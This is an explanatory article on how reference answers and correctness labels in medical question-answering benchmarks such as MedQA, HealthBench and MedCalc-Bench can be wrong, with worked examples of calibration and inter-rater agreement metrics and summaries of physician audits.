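# Ground truth for correctness labels when experts disagree in clinical question answering

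## What is a correctness label, and how can it be wrong?

Clinical question answering is the use of a computer system, today usually a large language model, to answer medical questions, such as which drug to give, which test to order, or what a set of symptoms suggests. Researchers measure a model's performance with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that each have a reference answer, which counts as right. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the reference answers make up the answer key. A correctness label marks a model's answer "right" or "wrong" after someone compares it with the reference answer or with a rubric, a list of criteria for grading free text. Accuracy is the share of answers labeled "right".

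Models now score very high on some of the older benchmarks. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on four medical benchmarks. The best two reached 94.7% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, compared with 87.0% for human experts. Each of the two had only 68 answers labelled "wrong", so even a few dozen faulty reference answers would make up a large part of those 68. Some reference answers are faulty because the people who write them make mistakes and disagree with one another, or because medical guidelines change after the answer key is published.

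### From an answer to a label

*Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) assembles 862 hard multiple-choice questions from eight older datasets. One case it discusses is a five-year-old girl with a fever and a painful leg, a week after a neighbour's cat bit her. An MRI suggests osteomyelitis, a bone infection. The options are five drug treatments, and the answer key lists B, ampicillin with sulbactam, which covers a bacterium associated with cat bites. A model that reasoned step by step chose E, vancomycin, because it gave too much weight to the severity of the infection and too little to the cat bite.

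To label that answer, a program first finds the chosen letter in the model's text. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, asked ten open models to begin each answer with the letter in square brackets, and searched for that pattern. In 5–6% of responses, the model did not follow the format, so a small language model matched the response to one of the options. The program then compares the letter with the key. E is not B, so the program labels the answer "wrong". Researchers usually store "wrong" as 0 and "right" as 1.

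Researchers also use the label to evaluate confidence estimators, which score how likely each model answer is to be right. Some estimators use the probability that the model assigned to its own words. Others ask the model to state how certain it is, or ask it the same question many times and measure how far the answers agree. Suppose that seven of ten responses to the cat-bite question are vancomycin, so the estimator gives that answer a confidence of 0.7. Whether 0.7 was a good score depends on whether vancomycin was right, and the label is the researcher's only evidence of that. The Brier score, one common measure, is the squared difference between confidence and label, averaged over all questions. The key marks vancomycin wrong, so the label is 0 and the penalty for this question is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. If the key is wrong and vancomycin is the better drug, the penalty for the same model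 output should be (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

This matters especially in medicine because confidence scores can decide which answers a clinician checks. A doctor who re-reads every output saves little time, so developers propose to send only the doubtful ones to a human. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) argues for systems that decline to answer below a confidence threshold and pass the case to an expert. Answers above the threshold then get less scrutiny, and Gitau warns that doctors under time pressure already tend to accept what an automated system gives them. Someone therefore has to measure how often confident answers are wrong. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) did this for thirteen "decision models", which return a choice and a probability for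 each option instead of text. Among MedQA answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the error rate ranged from 1.71% to 12.77%, depending on the model. Every question was scored against the original key, so a confident, correct answer would count as an error if the key was wrong. When the measured error rate is as low as 1.71%, a small number of such questions could change it substantially.

### Six ways for a label to be wrong

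An answer-key error is a reference answer that informed physicians reject after considering it. Shao and colleagues had four medical students look for questions with such errors. If any student flagged a question, the group reviewed it and dropped it if at least two students agreed with the objection. One dropped question was which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The answer key gave the ninth (glossopharyngeal) nerve, but the correct answer is the fifth (trigeminal) nerve, which supplies the main chewing muscles. A model that answers correctly is therefore labeled wrong.

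That question came from the speech-pathology part of MedExQA, a benchmark for less common specialties. All ten of Testoni and Calixto's models scored between 27% and 35% on this part, where random guessing gives 25%. The same models scored between 66.5% and 93.2% on MedExQA's clinical psychology questions. One bad question can't explain that gap, and the models may know little about speech pathology. But scores this close to chance are a reason to check the answer key before drawing conclusions about the models.

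A label that was correct when it was written can become wrong when clinical guidelines change. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) examines MedGUIDE, a benchmark based on the cancer guidelines of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network. The network issues four to six versions of its non-small-cell lung cancer guideline a year, and only 43.8% of the MedGUIDE questions on that disease still agree with the latest version, compared with 92.2% for liver cancer, where the guideline changes less. After Huang and colleagues trained a small model on current guidelines, its score rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on the liver questions but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on the lung questions. The outdated key made the model look worse at lung cancer when it had improved. On a separate set of lung cancer cases with up-to-date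 reference answers, the same training raised its score from 44.8% to 58.4%.

Conversely, a model that has learned outdated medical knowledge can do well on an outdated answer key. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) isolates 512 medical questions whose correct verdict changed over time, and reports that eight popular models did better on the older knowledge.

An underspecified question lacks information needed to answer it. Another item that Shao and colleagues dropped, from MedQA, describes a 60-year-old man with scaly patches and reddened skin, refers to an image, and asks for the most accurate description of his condition. The key is a tumour arising from T cells (a type of white blood cell) in the skin. That answer is correct, but the diagnosis depended on the photograph, which is missing from the text-only version. A model can still match the key through a good guess or because the question was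 in its training data, and it will then be marked correct for a diagnosis it had no proper basis to make. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 of the 1,273 MedQA test questions as possibly missing visual material, though they did not check whether each image was necessary.

A question can be impossible to answer because a picture or a number it depends on is missing. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of clinical calculations, and found that some questions lacked the numbers needed to answer them. The auditors suggest keeping these questions and changing the reference answer to "not available", so that a model gets credit for not inventing a number.

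An ambiguous question has more than one medically defensible answer. PubMedQA, a benchmark that asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe" about the abstract of a published study, has many questions that may be ambiguous. One is whether counting antral follicles (small fluid-filled sacs in the ovary) predicts the outcome of IVF better than a woman's age and hormone level do. The labeled answer is "maybe", but all twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison answered "yes". How many reservations turn a "yes" into a "maybe" is partly a matter of taste, and Nananukul and Kejriwal flagged such questions for review without calling them errors. *Aloe-Vision* (2026), which presents a medical model for images and text, gave its expert graders a special mark for ambiguous questions and removed any question that at least two experts marked.

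Experts can also disagree about a question that is complete and clearly worded. Gitau's example is the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, which under the World Health Organization's criteria requires that at least 10% of the cells in the bone marrow be clonal plasma cells. Plasma cells vary continuously from normal to highly abnormal, so two experienced haematologists may classify the same borderline cell differently. In Gitau's view neither is simply wrong, because the profession has never fully written down the standard they both apply. Editing can often fix an ambiguous question, but it can't settle how to classify a borderline cell. If the dataset's makers take a majority vote, the resulting label is definite and doesn't show that the cell was borderline.

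Finally, a label can be wrong because the grader misread the answer, since a good free-text answer may share few words with the reference answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from 2,576 questions and had the models answer in their own words. Because correct medical answers take many forms, they used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, instead of matching strings. The answers that the judge accepted contained on average 71% of the reference answer's words, with rarer words counting for more, so a program that required the exact wording would have rejected many of them. They hired a licensed veterinarian to review 50 of the judge's verdicts. The veterinarian agreed with 49 and flagged two of the answer keys as suspect.

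Multiple-choice tests also have some grading mistakes. Testoni and Calixto used a small model for badly formatted responses, which were 5–6% of the total, and it was correct on 92% of a hand-checked sample. Its errors therefore affect about 0.4–0.5% of all answers. This is small next to the other problems, but these errors occur before the answer is checked against the key. Other answers are only partly right, so neither label fits. The *Aloe-Vision* graders could mark an answer "partially correct", but a benchmark with only two labels has to count it as correct or incorrect.

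These failures are hard to tell apart. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) uses questions from the Spanish examination for specialist training, with written commentary by a physician. The physician's answer matched the exam key on 108 of 123 questions. For the other fifteen, we can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the key is wrong or out of date, the question has two good answers, or the physician made a mistake.

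### Random and systematic noise

Label noise is any difference between the labels used and the correct labels. Noise is random when it is unrelated to the question or the answer, as when a clerk accidentally reverses one label in fifty. Such errors are equally likely to affect strong and weak models. They make it harder to tell which model is better, but with enough questions the better model still scores higher.

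Systematic noise follows a pattern, so adding more questions of the same kind does not reduce it. In the lung cancer questions, for example, the answers falsely labeled "wrong" come from models with newer knowledge. In MedCalc-Bench, one recurring fault was incorrect logic for adding up a clinical score, and such a fault can repeat for every patient to whom the same rule applies.

Even a simple typing error in an answer key mostly penalizes the models that answer correctly. If the correct answer is B but the key lists C, every model that answers B is labeled wrong. Models that answer A or D are labeled wrong either way, and only those that answer C gain.

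Agreement among models can suggest such patterns but not prove them. All twelve of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the keyed one. Independent errors would be spread across more of the answer options. Either many of the keys are doubtful or the models share a mistake from overlapping training data, and we can't tell which from the count without physicians' judgements on those questions.

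### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. If it gives 50 answers at 80% confidence and 40 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 30 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into one number. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

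ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For example, suppose 100 answers fall into two bins. In the first, 60 answers have a confidence of 0.90 and 48 are right, so the accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.10. In the second, 40 answers have a confidence of 0.60 and 26 are right, so the accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Researchers generally regard values below 0.05 as good calibration, according to *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026).

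An estimator can have a low ECE without being useful. In the example, 74 of the 100 answers are right, so an estimator that gave every answer a confidence of 0.74 would have an ECE of zero, but it would not help a clinician choose which answers to check. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem with real models. Two open models were strongly overconfident on medical exam questions, and adjusting a single parameter removed most of the calibration error. But keeping only the confident answers helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

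The clinician needs a confidence score that ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all but 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Now suppose the answer key was wrong and the answer at 0.7 was right. All four right answers then rank above the one wrong answer, and the AUROC is 1.0.

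AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when calibration is poor. In Testoni and Calixto's tests, a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, answered only about 51% of obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly. Its AUROC on those questions was about 0.93, the highest of the models they compared, but its calibration was among the worst.

### Measuring agreement between raters

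When two physicians label the same answers, the obvious measure is the share on which they agree. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if two raters each kept their own proportion of "right" and "wrong" labels but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

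Suppose two pairs of raters each label 100 answers and agree on 90. In both pairs, each rater marks five answers correct that the other marks incorrect.

| | Both "wrong" | Both "right" | Split | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 88 | 2 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Pair B | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Each rater in pair A calls 7 answers "right" and 93 "wrong". By chance they would both say "right" with probability 0.07 × 0.07 and both say "wrong" with probability 0.93 × 0.93, for a total of 0.87. Their observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. Each rater in pair B calls half the answers "right", so chance agreement is 0.50 and, with the same observed agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

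The same thing happens in real data. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) used the records of two veterinary eye specialists who had judged whether dogs were fit for breeding. Almost all the verdicts were "yes". The specialists agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the data to make "yes" and "no" about equally common, while keeping 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

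Statisticians disagree about how to interpret this. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* argues that kappa unrealistically assumes raters guess and doesn't account for their expertise. Two experts may label most cases the same way because they recognise them correctly. But pair A's low kappa does reflect a real problem, because the raters agreed on only 2 of the 12 answers that at least one of them called "right". For anyone who needs to know which answers are right, the 90% agreement figure is more misleading than kappa.

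## Where do the reference answers in medical benchmarks come from?

Medical benchmarks usually take their reference answers from exams, research papers or case reports, or from physicians paid to write them. Each source introduces its own errors. It also matters how many people checked an answer, whether they saw a proposed answer before giving their own, and whether anyone recorded their disagreements.

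### Exam keys

MedMCQA, like MedQA, takes its questions from exams. It has over 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams in 21 specialties (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*). The compilers of both datasets copied the answers along with the questions, so the labels come from whoever wrote the exam or practice test. Neither dataset records how many examiners approved an item or whether any objected, so a user can't tell a unanimous answer from a contested one. Errors can enter when the examiner writes the answer, when the compiler copies the question without its image, or later, when medical practice changes.

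An exam key also shows only which of the listed options is best. For the girl with the cat bite, ampicillin with sulbactam is the best of five drugs. The key doesn't show whether a sixth drug would be better, or whether two of the five would be acceptable in practice.

Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) built *MedXpertQA* from exam questions, which they then changed. They collected 37,543 questions from licensing exams, 17 American specialty boards and several other sources, and kept 4,460. They cut most of the rest while selecting for difficulty. Eight models attempted the questions, and the researchers dropped any that one of the weaker models answered correctly in all four attempts. They also measured difficulty from human examinees' answers, using a version of the Brier score. For each option, they took the squared difference between the share of examinees who chose it and its label (1 for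 the keyed option, 0 for the others), then averaged over the options. A higher score means a harder question.

A question with a wrong key also looks hard. Suppose 80% of examinees choose B and 5% choose each of the other four options. If the key is B, the score is 0.01. If the key mistakenly lists C, the score is 0.31, so the question looks very difficult even though most people answered it correctly. This kind of filtering can therefore concentrate errors. If 200 of 10,000 questions have wrong keys, and a filter keeps half of those but only a tenth of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys rises from 2% to about 9%.

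Next, two models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) rephrased the questions so that a model under test could not just answer them from memory, and added wrong answers until each text question had ten options. Licensed physicians then reviewed all 4,683 remaining questions, deleted 223 and corrected most of the others in which they found problems. They found inapplicable options in 399 of the 2,578 text questions and inconsistent information in 73. They also found inconsistent information in 217 of the 2,105 questions with images.

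These counts mostly measure problems introduced by rewriting and have no category for a wrong key. Under the guidelines, reviewers were to reject an original question that was factually wrong or unanswerable, but otherwise to proofread the new text. They were not asked to answer the questions themselves and compare their answers with the key. The counts also don't show how often reviewers disagreed.

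Some problems survived the review. In one published example, the task is to identify which drug in a diabetic man's "current regimen" most likely caused his low blood sugar, but four of the ten options are drugs he does not take. The keyed answer is aspirin. One tested model chose atenolol, arguing that aspirin at low doses was an unlikely cause, and the question gives no dose. Zuo and colleagues attribute the model's choice to a misunderstanding, citing evidence that aspirin lowers glucose in diabetic patients. Outsiders can't check the original exam item because the researchers withhold their sources to keep the questions out of training data.

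### Study abstracts and case reports

PubMedQA takes its answers from research papers. Each of its 1,000 expert-labelled questions comes from the title of a published study, and the model sees the abstract without its conclusion. Two annotators labelled every question, one with the study's conclusion and one without it, like the model. They discussed any disagreements and removed the questions they still could not agree on. The first answers of the annotator without the conclusion matched the final label 78% of the time.

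So a trained reader with the same text as the model missed about one label in five. PubMedQA is better documented than the exam datasets because its original data file keeps both annotators' first answers beside the final label, but the file omits the questions they could not settle. Each label also summarises only what one study concluded. If the study was small, or a later trial contradicted it, the label can match the abstract and still give the wrong medical answer.

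Unlike exams and abstracts, case reports record what happened to a patient. The treating doctors write up a real case, often after a biopsy or months of follow-up, and a benchmark maker turns it into a question with the published diagnosis as the reference answer. One source is JAMA Clinical Challenge, a journal's collection of more than 1,700 case questions. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, could classify 1,277 of them and found that 711 ask for a diagnosis and 530 ask for the next step. Only about 232 of the next steps involve treatment, and the rest are further tests.

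A final diagnosis is usually a more reliable label than a successful treatment. A biopsy can confirm a tumour, but a patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it. Journals favour unusual cases, so the right answer is often one that a sensible doctor would rank low.

Further errors can enter when someone checks the reference answer against the wrong document. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a question from a published report on a 28-year-old woman with repeated attacks of pancreatitis. Her doctors found a variant in the cystic fibrosis gene and gave her ivacaftor, which acts on the protein that gene encodes. Her pancreatitis resolved. The right option was "effective, with low certainty". Kaul and Khurshid then applied two automatic checks from RxQA, a benchmark built from official drug labels. In these checks, Google's Gemini reads the drug's label and judges whether the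 proposed answer is right and whether the other options are wrong. The wrong answer, "ineffective", passed both checks.

A drug label covers approved uses, and doctors often prescribe outside them. When Kaul and Khurshid attached the case report, Gemini chose the right option. When they attached the same report but described an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol, Gemini correctly answered "ineffective". The model could reason about the drug, but it had received an unsuitable reference. Pharmacists also verify RxQA's questions, a step that this test left out. A similar benchmark, TreatmentPC, has no such step.

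### An exam question and a real patient

Exam writers can guarantee that a question has a single best answer because they start from the answer, but clinicians treating real patients have no such guarantee. For the guideline questions in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), physicians took a recommendation, wrote a question that leads to it, and added wrong options that reflect common misconceptions, outdated advice or advice for other patients.

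The benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, has 1,536 items of three kinds. It includes 319 guideline questions and 852 written scenarios. Each scenario has a stated question and only the information needed to answer it. The remaining 365 items use real laboratory reports, which keep all the results, including irrelevant ones, and don't identify the clinical problem. Ten models earned 97.5–99.7% of the points on the guideline questions, 29.2–65.8% on the written scenarios and 18.2–44.7% on the laboratory reports.

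That drop does not measure difficulty alone, because the answer format and the grading changed too. On the laboratory reports, some criteria required the model to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt only asked it to interpret the case. A correct interpretation without a citation lost those points. On average the models earned 16.5% of the points for matching a case to evidence and 36.6% for applying the evidence.

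Writing a reference answer for a full laboratory report also takes more judgment than writing one for an exam question. The exam writer leaves out whatever doesn't matter, but a physician with a full report has to decide which abnormal results deserve a comment, how urgent they are and what to do next, and another physician could reasonably decide differently.

### HealthBench and its rubrics

OpenAI's HealthBench replaces the single reference answer with a rubric. According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Models generated most of the conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the sum of points for all criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points, and negative scores count as zero.

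A single instruction can decide a response's whole score. Ravichandran and colleagues show a conversation with a clinician whose haemophilia patient keeps bleeding into a joint while his blood pressure drops. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and subtracts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. A response that mentioned only fluids got 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, which counts as zero. If it had also told the clinician to call for help at the start, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. Physicians could disagree about whether someone who is already treating the patient needs that instruction so early.

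Most HealthBench criteria apply to one conversation, but 34 consensus criteria apply to many. These are standard statements on matters such as emergency referral. Ravichandran and colleagues count 3,671 conversations with at least one positive consensus criterion. Several physicians had to agree that a consensus criterion was relevant to a conversation before it was added to that conversation's rubric. Kaul and Khurshid point out that this agreement does not cover whether a given answer meets the criterion.

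The consensus step therefore covers a small part of the grading. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria it used, 35,028 (85%) each applied to only one conversation.

OpenAI also had physicians grade model responses against the consensus criteria, and released the individual judgements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes this set, which has 60,896 judgements by 186 of the 262 physicians. Each judgement records an anonymous physician, a conversation, a response, a criterion and a verdict of "met" or "not met". The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion.

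The file keeps every verdict, and it shows that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. But Kaul and Khurshid found that 27,773 cases, or 94%, had exactly two graders. With only two graders, a split leaves no majority, and a third grader might have objected even where the two agreed. The file also has no verdicts on the conversation-specific criteria, which make up most of the benchmark.

*GAPS* (2025), which builds rubrics from guidelines, criticises HealthBench because its physicians wrote and weighted criteria without a formal link to medical evidence, so a reader who doubts a criterion has no source to check. The physicians may still have drawn on the evidence. In HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians, Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. They contrast this with studies of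 actual care, which put adherence to guidelines at around 55–60%. Outdated training or lack of knowledge among practising doctors probably explains part of the gap. Physicians may also rely on the official document when they grade an abstract case, but use more of their own judgement with a patient.

HealthBench Professional uses real conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report in *MDIA* that OpenAI selected 525 conversations from 15,079, covering 50 countries and 26 specialties. The rubrics have 1,135 criteria in total, about two per conversation. Answers written by physicians scored 0.437, compared with 0.481 for GPT-5.4.

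Physicians also did badly on *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians at leading hospitals to answer 285 cases, and a separate group graded the answers. On average, the answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria. Some may have been poor, but a rubric also lists everything its writers would like to see, and a busy doctor writes less than that, so an unmet criterion often reflects an omission rather than an error.

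Grading software can add errors even when the rubric is good. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that the standard program for running HealthBench Professional passed only the user's last message to the model, although 115 of the 525 conversations contain a follow-up. A model might receive "give me a table" with no indication of the subject, and then lose points under a rubric written for the whole conversation. When they passed the full conversation, their system's score rose from 0.610 to 0.660, as graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

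### Labels from real cases and traceable evidence

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new questions every week from online medical communities where verified physicians reply. The benchmark has 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria. A small language model extracts the physician's advice, and a larger one compares each piece of advice with guidelines and research papers. If the evidence contradicts any piece, the whole case is discarded. The small model then turns the remaining advice into criteria and assigns their weights.

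A case needs only one verified physician's reply, so the reference can be one person's opinion. The evidence check may catch bad advice, but it also discards replies from physicians who had a good reason to depart from the guideline, and it leaves no disagreement in the final data. Two physicians checked a sample of 50 cases with 292 criteria, but they rated existing advice and criteria rather than write their own.

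Zhao and colleagues involved more people in turning evidence into labels. Fourteen clinicians worked on Med Evidence Bench: two set the scope, seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. Every criterion that makes a medical claim links to a specific passage in a specific version of a source, from a library of about 40,000 documents. A language model compared each criterion with the library and flagged evidence that was missing or did not fit the patient. Physicians revised flagged criteria and resubmitted them until they passed.

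When a guideline changes, the links should show which criteria need review. This would help with problems like the lung cancer questions in MedGUIDE, though Zhao and colleagues have not yet tried it across successive versions of a guideline. Each criterion's record includes the source, the threshold and the certainty of the evidence, but no dissenting opinions. Most of the sources are Chinese, so an answer that follows an equivalent foreign guideline may get no credit.

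A label traceable to a guideline can still be wrong for a particular patient. Kaul and Khurshid discuss an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs who was taking diltiazem, a blood pressure drug, and furosemide, which removes fluid. Her doctor realised that diltiazem was causing the swelling, stopped it and reduced the furosemide, and the treatment worked. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that cites guidelines, recommended more furosemide. The doctor's plan could lose marks under a rubric drawn only from heart failure guidelines.

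### Answering first or approving a draft

In many of these procedures, physicians review something that another person or a model has already written. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests models on 100 tasks in health records, a panel of 11 physicians sees the text before and after every proposed edit and approves or rejects the change. This is efficient and catches clear mistakes. But reviewers may approve an answer that differs from the one they would have written, and nobody learns of the difference.

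Zheng and colleagues had a second physician review every *ClinConsensus* case. In the largest part of the project, a case could go through up to three rounds of revision before it was dropped. Disagreements led to edits or deletions, so the finished rubric looks unanimous. They also excluded cases on which existing models scored above 50%, which, as with MedXpertQA, can favour cases with faulty criteria. Few benchmarks do more, partly because of the physician time required. Each case took 8–16 hours of physician time to write and another 2–4 hours to review.

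Collecting answers independently shows more about how much experts disagree. For *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, four to six experts answered each question without seeing one another's responses. *K-Bench* (2026), which covers high-risk mental health conversations, collected at least three independent ratings of every transcript. It used the most common rating for each item and sent ties and other discrepancies to adjudication. The clinicians had first practised on five transcripts and received feedback on the expected ratings, so some of their agreement may come from the training. *K-Bench* also kept all 51,146 individual ratings, so later researchers can check whether a label came from a unanimous group or a narrow majority.

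## How many reference answers are wrong, and how was this found out?

Estimates of how many reference answers are wrong range from about 3% for MedQA to more than a quarter for MedCalc-Bench. They come from audits, in which people or models check finished questions for errors. The estimates vary partly because benchmarks differ in quality, and partly because auditors differ in which questions they check, how many people review each one and what they count as an error. Any of these choices can change the estimate severalfold.

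### Eighteen physicians relabel MedQA

Google's medical model, Med-Gemini, answered 91.1% of the MedQA test questions correctly. To find out how much of the remaining error was due to the test itself, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, recruited 18 US primary care physicians to review all 1,273 questions. At least three physicians reviewed each question independently.

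The form had two steps. In the first, the physician saw the question and its four options and could choose one, several or none. The physician then noted whether the question referred to anything missing, such as a figure or a laboratory result, and whether having it would change the answer. In the second step, the physician saw the answer key and could revise. Saab and colleagues chose this order because someone who already knows the key may not notice that the question needs a picture.

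The revised answer determined the verdict. Suppose the key is B and a physician first chose D. If she kept only D, that counted as a vote that the key was wrong. If she chose both B and D, it counted as a vote that the question was ambiguous. If she switched to B, the key counted as correct.

Saab and colleagues combined the votes by drawing a committee of three from the physicians who had rated each question, and repeated this 1,000 times. The same physician could be drawn more than once. When all three votes had to agree, an average of 3.8% of questions (about 48) lacked information, 2.9% (about 37) had a likely answer-key error and 0.7% (about 9) were ambiguous. For comparison, the best two models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests each had 68 answers marked wrong.

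The share of questions discarded depends heavily on the voting rule. Using the same physicians' answers, Saab and colleagues discarded up to 20.9% of the questions when they required a majority vote instead of a unanimous one. Even the unanimous rule can count a question when only two of its three physicians reject the key. The three votes are drawn with replacement, so there is a (2/3)³, or 30%, chance that all three come from those two physicians, and the question adds 0.3 to the average count.

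Saab and colleagues defend the exclusions by pointing to high agreement. Individual physicians agreed with the unanimous verdict on answer-key errors 87.6% of the time. But that verdict was "error" so rarely that a physician who accepted every key would have agreed about 97% of the time. The 12.4% of disagreements must come mostly from physicians who rejected a key that a colleague accepted, so one physician working alone would have rejected roughly 10–15% of the keys.

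Some of those lone objections were probably mistakes. The physicians were generalists answering questions from many specialties, they were not instructed to look anything up, and they spent an average of 255 seconds on each question. Others may have been valid objections that only one of the three physicians knew enough to make.

### Did the physicians learn from the key or defer to it?

Saab and colleagues also measured the overlap between the options two physicians chose for the same question. It averaged about 50% before the physicians saw the answer key and about 76% afterwards.

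Overlap is not accuracy, but a simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose each physician chose one option, matched the key with probability p on every question, and otherwise picked evenly among the other three options. The expected overlap is then:

overlap = p² + (1 − p)² ÷ 3

An overlap of 50% corresponds to a p of about 0.68, and an overlap of 76% to about 0.87. By this estimate, the physicians changed nearly a fifth of all answers to match the key once they saw it.

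The physicians may have learned something from the key. A family doctor who last thought about a rare metabolic disease in medical school may answer wrongly at first, then recognise the right answer on seeing it. Or the key may have anchored them, meaning that they moved towards it because it was the official answer and, if unsure, they had little reason to dispute it.

The results fit a mixture of the two. Overlap rose from 51% to 78% on questions that Med-Gemini answered correctly, but only from 36% to 55% on questions that it missed. In the simple model, physicians who had first chosen another answer switched to the key about 60% of the time in the first group and about 40% in the second. If they had deferred to any official answer, the two rates would have been equal. They seem to have rejected some keys, more often when Med-Gemini had also chosen a different answer.

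There are also signs that physicians deferred to the answer key. After Saab and colleagues set aside the questions with missing information or wrong keys, physicians chose an average of 1.065 options before seeing the key and 1.119 afterwards. Some apparently kept their own answer and added the official one. They may have realised that both were acceptable, or they may have been compromising.

To separate learning from anchoring, researchers could show some physicians a deliberately wrong key and count how many adopt it, or ask for a source whenever a physician changes an answer. Saab and colleagues did neither. Their figure of 2.9% for wrong keys in MedQA is probably too low, because one physician deferring to a wrong key was usually enough to prevent a unanimous vote against it. The answers from the first step don't give a better estimate, because they include the ordinary mistakes that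 a generalist makes without a textbook.

### A benchmark that GPT-4 helped to label

Human examiners wrote the MedQA answers, but MedCalc-Bench produced its reference answers mostly automatically. The benchmark tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and compute a medical score, such as CURB-65, which grades the severity of pneumonia. It needed answers for about 11,000 pairs of notes and questions, covering 55 calculators. GPT-3.5 matched the notes to suitable calculators. GPT-4 then extracted the relevant values from each note, such as age, symptoms and laboratory results, and Python scripts computed the score from them.

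An error at any of these steps produces a wrong reference answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, an audit by a team at Stanford, has an example of each:

- GPT-4 apparently mistook haemoglobin for albumin, a different blood protein, and extracted a value that is physiologically impossible.
- A script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one component twice.
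- One question asked for a sodium correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but this patient's blood sugar was low.

The auditors checked the 1,047 test questions of the original release in three phases. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, reviewed each reference answer together with the extracted values and the scoring rule. The auditors ran it five times per question and counted an answer as a likely error if at least four runs found a clinically meaningful problem. This flagged 279 answers (26.6%) across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician on the team picked seven flagged cases from his own field and agreed with the model on all of them.

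In the second phase, the same model recomputed every score from only the note and the question, and it could answer "not available". The auditors adopted a result as the new reference answer when at least four of five runs agreed, or when three agreed and a fourth came close. This produced new answers for 887 questions. Of these, 220 differed from the original answer by more than 5%, and another 66 were "not available". These 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test set.

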